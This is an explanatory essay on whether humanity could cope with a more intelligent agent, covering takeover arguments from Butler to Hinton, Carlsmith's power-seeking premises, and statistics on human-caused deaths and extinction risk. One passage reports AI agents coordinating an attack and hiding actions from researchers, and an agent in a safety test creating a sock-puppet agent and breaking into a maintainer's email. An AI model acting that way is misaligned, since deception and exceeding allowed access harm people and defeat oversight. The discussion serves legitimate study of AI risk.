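# Can humanity cope with a competitor more intelligent than itself?

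## The question and the arguments built on it

As far as anyone knows, humans have never shared the world with anything more intelligent than themselves. Writers have asked since the nineteenth century whether humans could cope with such a thing if it appeared and wanted some of what they want. Nearly everyone who asks this now has artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but the question would be much the same for visitors from space, or for a new kind of person or animal bred for intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) briefly makes this point about new biological agents.

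### What the words mean

*Intelligence* is the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation by learning, predicting and planning. In slides for a lecture, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used a broader definition, under which people and machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. If success alone were the measure, a rich fool who always gets his way would count as intelligent, and "the more intelligent side wins" would be true by definition. Carlsmith avoids this problem by using "more intelligent" to mean only that one agent is better than another at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering.

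*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose. Its sources include intelligence, numbers, weapons, wealth, allies and position. A dictator can jail a physicist who is far more intelligent than he is.

Some people deny that "more intelligent than" means anything, because intelligence has too many dimensions. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued this about AI. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, but this does little to protect them from humans. Carlsmith replies that houses also have many dimensions, yet people can still prefer a mansion to a shack.

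An *agent* is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person, a company, a government or an AI system. Carlsmith counts companies as human, even though they already do things that no single person could, because human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not hold for a company with no people in it. A *superintelligence* is an agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. A pocket calculator is not a superintelligence, because it greatly exceeds them in only one kind and is not an agent.

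A *competitor* is an agent that leaves less for others when it gets what it wants. It need not be hostile, just as a farmer who drains a marsh need not dislike the frogs that live there. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who wrote that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they are going to have conflict.

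*Coping* means surviving and keeping a real say over one's own future. People who survived without that say, even comfortably, would have failed to cope, and much of the literature is about this outcome. Failing to cope overlaps only partly with *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise that losing that say would be an existential catastrophe. An AI system is *misaligned* if its goals differ from what the people responsible for it intend.

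### Who has asked the question

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was the young Samuel Butler, later a novelist, who applied the new theory of evolution to steam engines and watches. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. In his account, people would live rather pleasantly. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", well fed and kindly treated, because the machines would need people to build and mend them. Butler then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, but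 his comparison with the horse and the dog describes a future in which humans survive but have no say in what happens to them.

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and asked "then where should we be?" He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought the species would still feel greatly humbled. He likened the danger to the chance that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity, which he said nobody worries about because people have lived with these animals for a long time without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if they overtook people at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

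In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how the gap between machine and human intelligence might open quickly. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

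Good knew that this was a large proviso. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Another writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and by 1965 Good was valuing the machine at a million Keyneses, though he warned that "the sign is uncertain".

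Later writers mostly used apes in place of the pig and the rat. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) observed that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The fate of humans, he argued, would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. He allowed humans one advantage, that they get to make the first move. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, summarized his fear as humanity finding itself "outmatched by a smarter competitor". *The Economist*'s reviewer wrote of "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth".

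In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave the ape comparison its usual name, the "gorilla problem". In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, he describes it as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are substantially more intelligent than they are. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow.

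The best-known person asking the question in autumn 2026 is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who spent his career on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. In September, after a closed briefing for US senators, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In an interview the following week, he said that an AI much smarter than people would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he said humans were creating "alien beings" and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

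*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a November lecture in Toronto at which Hinton admitted that he and his peers had always assumed neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. But he pointed out that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, except that the gap could be much greater.

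The AI systems of late 2026 make this a practical question. Companies now run their models as agents that work on tasks by themselves, sometimes in large groups. In July hundreds of agents mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. According to Hinton's account, as relayed by Ma, they also worked out how to collaborate and how to hide their actions from the researchers. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the software's human maintainer obstructed it, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Field takes this story from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who told the Toronto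 audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Claude has also helped discover an enzyme system with properties like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Hinton thinks superintelligence is still to come but is closer than he ever believed.

### The second species argument

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the ape comparison the form of an argument and called it the "second species" argument. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the general run of human mental work.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better at the tasks by which humans keep that control. If they don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo breaks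 this into four claims, and holds that there is a significant chance of all four coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, so that they aim at outcomes people do not want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

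Ngo also gives reasons for each claim. He argues that many ways of training an AI reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and that some goals will grow in scope when the AI applies them to new situations. Human desires are complicated, and existing tools are inadequate for making an AI's goals match them. The AIs would gain control through better intelligence, technology and coordination. Much would depend on how fast AI developed, how transparent the systems were, how tightly people constrained them and how well people cooperated. Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. He concedes that his reasoning about their goals may treat machines too much like humans.

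AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments of this kind, has a barer version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they have better cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. So a new "species" with abilities better than human ones would come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
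4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

This version says nothing about goals. An AI that ruled over humans and looked after them very well would satisfy every line of it, whereas Ngo's argument requires that the AI has the wrong goals. In a longer treatment for AI Impacts, Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart add that the future would then lose most of its value. They explain dominance by pointing out that when humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, the humans tend to get their way.

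Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in the 2024 essay that opens the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The argument is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. Carlsmith calls it "very far from airtight" and uses it only when there is time for just two sentences.

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a longer version of the argument, with six premises. The first is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use. The fourth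 is that some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

He also noticed that the comparison with apes is imperfect, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can steer much of how they build AI. Other critics reply that clever animals do not generally rule over stupider ones, that human success owes more to culture than to individual intelligence, or that leaders manage perfectly well with staff smarter than themselves.

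### The human record argument

It is possible to reach a similar conclusion without mentioning an ape. Ask what has most endangered people and a common answer is other people. Ask what makes people so dangerous and a common answer is that they are clever. Something cleverer still ought then to be worse. Written out in full, the argument takes six premises:

1. People have been the greatest danger to people.
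2. Intelligence made them so.
3. A more intelligent agent would have more power than people have.
4. It would compete with people.
5. The weaker parties in such contests have usually lost.
6. People would not respond well enough to escape the same result.

Therefore humanity may not cope.

These claims are of very different kinds. Whether people have been the greatest danger to people is largely a matter of counting. The claim that intelligence is the reason is about causes, and there are alternative explanations, since humans are unusual in other ways too. The definitions above leave open whether intelligence leads to power, which could not be tested if intelligence simply meant getting one's way.

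The premise about competition can hold even if nobody builds a malicious machine. Hinton's example, which Ma reports, is an AI tasked with reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But even that AI may adopt subgoals, intermediate aims that help with the task, such as staying in operation. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, with an agent that wanted power, which would be trying to spread and would work against the people who tried to stop it.

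The six premises also do not form a simple chain. The record of what people have done to each other is evidence that intelligence brings power, but someone could reject that evidence and still believe that a superintelligence would be powerful, for example because of what happened to the gorillas. The other premises are harder to drop. A powerful agent that wants nothing people want is not a competitor, and if people can hold a competitor off, they have coped with it. The conclusion is only that humanity *may* not cope, because if weaker parties have "usually" lost, they must sometimes have survived.

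None of the ten arguments on AI Impacts' list takes quite this form. The closest is "human non-alignment", in which the danger comes from people. People who more or less agree about what is good in the present world might, with much more power, choose outcomes that others would think catastrophic, and AI may give some of them that power.

People draw two opposite conclusions from the premise that humans have been the greatest danger to each other. One is that humans will remain the real danger, whatever the machines can do. The other is that a wiser agent could protect them from each other. Butler's machines had no evil passions, jealousy or avarice. Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought such machines might solve the problems that "microbes and men" had made.

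## Have humans been their own greatest danger?

The human record argument begins with the claim that people have been the greatest danger to people. This could mean that people have caused more deaths than anything else, or that they are more likely than anything else to end humanity. These claims are different, though easy to confuse. Heart disease kills millions of people every year but has no prospect of wiping out the species, whereas an all-out nuclear war, which has never happened, might come close.

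### What kills people now

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, estimates that 61 million people died in 2023. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) ranks heart disease first, with 9.5 million deaths, and stroke second, with 6.8 million. Anderson's *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World’s Top 10 Causes Of Death* (2026) reports that noncommunicable diseases accounted for 74 per cent of deaths, up from 58 per cent in 2000.

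Killings are harder to total, because the best counts come from different organisations and cover different years. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, including wars, fights between groups such as drug cartels, and massacres of civilians. That made 2025 one of the bloodiest years since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

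*The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) gives a homicide rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, but no count. Its prison figures, 11.6 million people or 145 per 100,000, imply a world population of 8.0 billion, and therefore about 408,000 homicides. This fits the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's finding that the yearly number had stayed between roughly 400,000 and 450,000 for two decades, apart from a spike in 2021.

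The share of deaths that are killings is then:

244,600 + 408,000 = 652,600

652,600 ÷ 61,000,000 ≈ 1.1 per cent

Some cartel killings may appear in both counts, but too few to matter. The table divides every figure by 61 million, whatever year the figure comes from.

| Cause of death | Deaths | Year | Share of 61 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.5 million | 2023 | 16% |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 2023 | 11% |
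| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.7 million | 2023 | 4.4% |
| Suicide | 727,000 | 2021 | 1.2% |
| Homicide | 408,000 | 2024 | 0.7% |
| War and other organised violence | 244,600 | 2025 | 0.4% |

Suicide has its own row because the person who dies is also the person who acts, so it is doubtful whether it counts as people being a danger to *each other*. WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide, and its *Suicide data* gives suicide's share of all deaths in 2021 as 1.1 per cent. Suicide and the killings together make up about 2.3 per cent.

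Pneumonia and similar infections alone kill about four times as many people as war and homicide together. All infectious diseases killed roughly 8 million people in 2023, about twelve for every person killed by someone else. The gap is far wider in a pandemic. WHO estimates that COVID-19 directly killed 9.4 million people in 2021. Homicide killed about 458,000 that year, more than war and terrorism combined, according to UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*.

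These figures are less certain than they look. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023 were recorded with meaningful information about the cause, and the causes of the rest are modelled. War deaths are especially uncertain. The UN's human rights office documented 37,163 civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2025, 23 per cent fewer than the year before. For the same year, Uppsala University recorded about 76,500 deaths from "one-sided violence", mostly massacres of civilians, a rise of more than 400 per cent. The two bodies use different definitions and standards of proof, but it is awkward that they disagree even about whether deaths rose or fell.

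War also kills people indirectly, through hunger and disease. In 2008 the Geneva Declaration, a diplomatic initiative on armed violence, suggested that four indirect deaths for each direct one was a reasonable average for recent conflicts. Applying that ratio to 2025 gives about 1.2 million war deaths. Adding homicides brings the total to 1.6 million, or 2.7 per cent of all deaths, which is still well below the number caused by pneumonia. The errors in these figures would have to be enormous and all in the same direction to change the ranking.

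A better objection is that people also cause many deaths unintentionally. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year and road crashes kill about 1.2 million. Adding these to the killings brings the share of deaths caused by people to around 15 per cent, slightly more than infectious disease. A competitor need not be hostile, as the example of the farmer and the frogs showed, so it would be odd to exclude these deaths just because nobody intended them. But most people who die from smoking chose to start, and it is not obvious where to stop counting. Most people who caught influenza, for example, caught it from someone else. If every death that another person could have prevented counts as a death caused by people, the premise becomes true only because of how deaths are classified.

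The figures do support a narrower claim: among agents, which excludes germs and blocked arteries, humans are clearly the greatest danger to humans. Snakes kill something like 100,000 people a year, and no wild predator kills nearly as many. This may be the comparison that matters for an argument about meeting a new agent, but it shows rather little, because most other animals have no reason to go after people and strong reasons to avoid them.

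### The century of the world wars

The 2020s may seem an unfair decade to judge people by, since the twentieth century had two world wars, the Holocaust and the famines under Stalin and Mao. In *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century* (2006), the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg estimated that people killed, or chose to let die, about 231 million others in that century. This count is generous because it includes political killings and famines as well as wars.

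The usual estimate for smallpox in the same century is 300 million. Smallpox did this in 77 years, since the last natural case was in 1977. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker worked with a figure of about 6 billion for all the deaths of the century, which gives these shares:

- wars, mass killings and man-made famines: 231 million ÷ 6 billion ≈ 3.9 per cent
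- smallpox: 300 million ÷ 6 billion = 5 per cent

Neither number is very reliable. Most smallpox deaths went unreported, and some writers put the toll at 500 million. The true toll of killing would only have to be about 30 per cent higher than Leitenberg's total to match smallpox. But this comparison includes only one disease. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million more people, well over twice as many as the First World War, and tuberculosis and malaria killed people every year of the century.

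Averages obscure how deadly violence has been at particular times and places. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people in six years, so violence may have caused roughly a fifth of all deaths in the world during that time. In Rwanda in the spring of 1994, or in Warsaw in 1943, people were in far more danger from other people than from any infectious disease.

The worst wars account for so much of the total death toll that a peaceful period reveals little about the danger of war. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), analysed wars over two thousand years and found that an ordinary sample of years will probably understate the long-run average toll, because it is likely to miss the rare enormous war. They later found the same pattern in epidemics. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's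 population, which no war has done. Allowing for rare disasters therefore makes both war and disease look more dangerous, and does not obviously change which is the greater danger.

### Before states and hospitals

Police, vaccines and clean water now protect most people until old age, so perhaps the record that matters is the much longer one before these existed. In *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan pooled the best records of death among living hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. Illness, most of it infectious, caused 70 per cent of deaths, and degenerative disease caused 9 per cent. Violence and accidents together caused 20 per cent, so violence alone must have caused less than that.

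The average covers very different peoples. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado report in *Ache Life History* (1996) that violence caused more than half of all deaths among the Aché of Paraguay when they lived in the forest, before peaceful contact with outsiders. People were the greatest danger to the Aché, but many of the killers were Paraguayan settlers, so the case is a poor guide to life in a world of hunter-gatherers. Outsiders also brought new diseases to many of the peoples in Gurven and Kaplan's sample, which raises the share of deaths from illness.

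Archaeologists have argued for decades about how violent prehistory was. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), Lawrence Keeley accused the profession of having "pacified" the past. He collected evidence of mass graves, fortified villages and arrowheads lodged in bones, and argued that wars between small societies had often killed a larger share of the population than modern wars do. In 2009 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated from burial sites and studies of living hunter-gatherers that war had caused about 14 per cent of deaths. He wanted to know whether war was deadly enough to have favoured altruism within groups. Some theories that conflict between groups drove the evolution of intelligence also depend on a high death rate from war.

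Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg disputed the picture in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013). They searched the ethnographic records of 21 societies of nomadic foragers, whose way of life they considered closest to that of early humans, and found 148 killings. In more than half of these, the killer acted alone, and almost two thirds resulted from accidents, family quarrels, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Nearly half came from a single people, the Tiwi of northern Australia. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were homicides, some were part of feuds, and very few were acts of war.

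Much of the disagreement is about which societies to count. Keeley's side includes settled villages and people who farmed or rode horses, but Fry and Söderberg think these came too late to be evidence about early humans. Keeley's defenders answer that colonial governments had often stopped raiding before anthropologists arrived. Bones cannot easily settle the question. A spear through the stomach leaves no mark on a skeleton, a broken skull may come from a fall, and archaeologists are more likely to write up a massacre than a cemetery with no signs of violence. In 2021, a team led by Isabelle Crevecoeur re-examined 61 skeletons from Jebel Sahaba, a burial ground in Sudan more than 13,000 years old, and found injuries on 41 of them. Some of the wounds had healed, so people there had lived through earlier attacks, but nobody knows how typical the site was.

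The dispute, however, is mostly about whether the killing was war. That matters less for whether people were their own greatest danger, because a man speared by his brother-in-law in a quarrel counts towards that premise as much as one killed in battle. If Bowles's 14 per cent is right, illness still killed several times as many people.

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), José María Gómez and colleagues gathered records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of deaths in each species caused by its own members. The average was about 0.3 per cent. They then used the mammal family tree to predict the share for humans from that of their relatives. The prediction was about 2 per cent, roughly six times the average, because humans belong to a violent branch of the tree. The Palaeolithic remains in their data gave a similar figure.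 The share was much higher in some later periods, and today it is 1.1 per cent, which is lower than predicted.

Two per cent is a high share of deaths for a mammal to suffer from its own species, but among meerkats the share is about a fifth. The comparison is imperfect because it sets evidence from human skeletons against field observations of other animals, and because infanticide makes up much of the killing in some species. Even so, the 2 per cent estimate would have to be far too low for killing by other humans to be the leading cause of death.

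### How likely nature is to end humanity

None of this bears much on extinction, because a cause of death can be very common without threatening the species, or rare and still threaten it. There are no past human extinctions to count, so the evidence has to come from our survival so far.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use that fact in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to set an upper limit on the combined danger from all natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and any that nobody has thought of. Suppose that natural causes have the same chance, μ, of wiping out humanity each year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving T years in a row is (1 − μ)^T, which is very nearly e^(−μT) when μ is small.

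*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 87,000 a year:

μT = 200,000 ÷ 87,000 ≈ 2.3

e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.10

If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000 a year, humans would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long. A higher risk would make their survival even less likely, so the true risk is likely to be lower. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of survival falls below one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard it as almost guaranteed that the risk is below that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

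The 10 per cent is the chance that humans would have survived if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high. Calculating the second number would require some view of which risks were plausible before looking at the record.

A deeper worry is survivorship bias. Only a species that survived can work out its chances, so even a very lucky humanity would find no extinction in its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is unlikely to change their limits, because the limits agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, the typical lifespans of other hominin species, and the frequency of mass extinctions. Humans can study a mammal species whether or not it survived, so those records are not biased in the same way.

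The limit applies only to dangers that people have not made worse. A new influenza that starts in a crowded poultry shed and crosses the world by plane is only partly natural. Having survived 200,000 years in small, scattered bands is little reassurance about such a disease, and no reassurance about weapons that people have invented.

### What people have added

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that paper with two others, later estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from human causes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or so ahead. Both groups estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower outcome than Ord's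 existential catastrophe.

| Source of the danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | about 0.01% | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Nuclear war | about 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | about 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

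In all three columns, human causes are a greater danger than natural ones, although Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 300 times the superforecasters'. Even the superforecasters, by far the least worried, put the combined risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics at about twenty times the risk from all natural causes.

The totals can't fairly support the human record argument, because AI is the largest single item in each column. The argument is meant to show that a more intelligent agent would be dangerous, so counting that danger among its premises would assume the conclusion. Without AI, Ord's estimates for human causes come to roughly 1 in 11, which is still about 900 times his figure for natural causes. Most of that 1 in 11 comes from engineered pandemics and from dangers that Ord groups as "other" or calls unforeseen.

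Unlike the natural limit, these numbers rest on reading, argument and judgement rather than a long record, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the calculation for natural extinction starts from 1945, when people first exploded a nuclear weapon, it covers only 81 years. A 10 per cent chance of surviving 81 years corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 35 a year, or 94 per cent a century. Survival since 1945 is therefore compatible with a danger that would almost certainly destroy humanity by 2100 or soon after, and also with no danger at all.

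The long record does show that a risk as high as Ord's estimate must be new. If humans had faced a 1 in 6 chance of destruction in each of the past 2,000 centuries, there would have been virtually no chance of anyone surviving.

The superforecasters' skill is also of limited help. They earned their name on questions that could be checked within months or a few years, and nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction. In 2022 the two groups spent months exchanging arguments and ended nearly as far apart as they began. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked their shorter-range predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would progress, and that the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. Surveys of AI researchers have the same weakness, because knowing how to build a system does not make someone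 good at predicting what it will do to civilisation. In a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, the typical answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad.

There are reasons to think that human extinction would be very hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn of the threat and respond in time. A nuclear war could be terrible and still fall far short of this. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people. About 3 billion would still be alive, though nobody knows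 whether they could rebuild.

### The missiles that were not there

The best evidence that the danger is real comes from the times when nuclear war nearly happened. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Tensions were already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm, in part because ground radar had found nothing and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

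American systems have failed too. On 9 November 1979, warning screens at the US air defence headquarters and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live system.

Cases like these are hard to turn into a probability because they can be read in two ways. The world may have survived by luck, because another officer might have believed the screen. Or the safeguards may have worked, since in both cases people looked for a second source to confirm the warning and did not find one. Petrov would not have ordered a launch himself, and nobody can say what the Soviet leadership would have done if his report had been different. The cases do show that by 1979 people had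 built something that, unlike any natural danger in the record, could kill hundreds of millions of them within hours through a clerical error.

Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that people have been the main cause of human deaths. Disease has killed far more, in prehistory as well as now, except in particular places and years. People have, however, killed more people than any other agent has. As a claim about extinction, the premise is probably true, but only since 1945, and the evidence is mostly informed opinion and a few occasions when nuclear war came close. For nearly all of the past 200,000 years, people were just as intelligent as they are now but had no means of destroying themselves, which is evidence against the claim that intelligence alone made them dangerous.

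## Is intelligence what makes humans dangerous?

Premise 2 of the human record argument holds that intelligence made people dangerous to each other. A well-known theory of human evolution partly reverses this, holding that people became intelligent because they were dangerous to each other. In *Darwin's challenges and the future of human society*, the zoologist Richard Alexander traces the idea to a lecture he gave in 1967, in which he suggested that humans had become their own principal hostile force of nature. He thought no other species had done this.

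### Alexander's arms race

The theory goes in steps:

1. Tools, weapons and perhaps fire made early humans unusually good at getting food and keeping predators away.
2. How many descendants someone left then depended more and more on how they fared against other people.
3. A lone person usually loses to a group, so people needed allies. Keeping allies meant guessing what others were thinking, remembering who had helped and noticing who was lying.
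4. Being clever helped only if one was cleverer than one's rivals. Each improvement on one side therefore put pressure on the other, as in an arms race.
5. Cleverer people also hunted and foraged better, so populations grew and there were more rivals to deal with.

In *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) call a species "ecologically dominant" when competition among its own members shapes its evolution more than predators, climate or hunger do. Cold viruses are hugely successful but not dominant, because outside forces still shape them. Most arms races in nature reach a limit. A brighter tail helps a male guppy attract females, for example, until it attracts too many predators. Flinn and colleagues argue that human alliances had no such limit, because a band that had grown as large as its food supply allowed could still join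 up with other bands.

Disease killed many more early humans than violence did, but this doesn't count against Alexander's argument, because disease selects for resistance to disease, whereas competing with rivals who plan ahead selects for planning further ahead. If Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg are right that nomadic foragers seldom went to war, that would matter more, because quarrels within the band would then have had to drive most of the increase in intelligence.

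Alexander suspected that affection and loyalty within groups evolved partly because they helped groups defeat each other. One of his epigraphs is Robert Bigelow's remark that a hydrogen bomb shows "mankind's enormous capacity for friendly cooperation". If Alexander was right, humans became dangerous less because individuals were clever than because clever people trusted one another.

### Fossils and skulls

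Flinn and colleagues looked for fossil evidence that might contradict the theory. Brains began to grow substantially about two million years ago, long after human ancestors had started walking upright and more than half a million years after the first stone tools, so neither walking upright nor making tools can have been enough to start this growth. The mastery of nature that the theory requires seems to have come at about the right time, with *Homo erectus*, which had smaller teeth, ate more meat and spread as far as Georgia and Java.

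If better hunting had driven brain growth, brains should have jumped in size when hunting improved. Flinn and colleagues found no such jump with the spear, which people had by 400,000 years ago, or with the bow. They also argued that if harsh climates had been responsible, people in the harshest places should have had the largest brains, and they saw no sign of this. They conceded that the evidence was "not tight" and, in the paper's abstract, that strong or direct tests are difficult.

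A comparison of 109 fossil skulls soon challenged the point about climate. It found that latitude could account for more than 22 per cent of the variation in size, and changes in temperature over time for as much as 52 per cent. In 2009 Geary and a colleague tested the explanations against each other on 175 skulls between 1.9 million and 10,000 years old. They recorded the latitude of each site, its average temperature, how much the temperature varied over the year, and how common harmful parasites were. They added two measures of how unstable the climate had been in that period and a stand-in for population density. Unstable climates and varying temperatures each helped to predict skull size, but population density was the strongest predictor. Geary and his colleague concluded that there had been several pressures and that social competition was the main one.

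Population density is a doubtful measure of competition, though. Large brains may have caused the crowding, since cleverer people can feed more children. Density also reflects how many people there are to learn from, not only how many there are to compete with. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* raises a similar problem with group size in living primates, which combines competition, the difficulty of coordinating and the chance to learn. Density and brain size also both rose over the period, as did many other things, so their correlation may not mean that one caused the other.

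*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel et al., 2024) found that brains grew over time within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. This growth seems to have reinforced itself, as it would in an arms race, but other self-reinforcing processes could also explain it.

### What a large brain costs

A human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a mathematical model to work out what sort of life could support such a brain. In the model, a female divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses a lot of energy, but it stores skills that she uses to get more. She faces four kinds of problem, and the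 researchers tried these in every proportion to see which mix produced human-sized brains and bodies.

| Kind of problem | Example | Share in the best match to modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Me against nature | Foraging alone | 60% |
| Us against nature | Foraging with a partner | 30% |
| Us against them | Two people outwitting two others | 10% |
| Me against you | Outwitting one other person | 0% |

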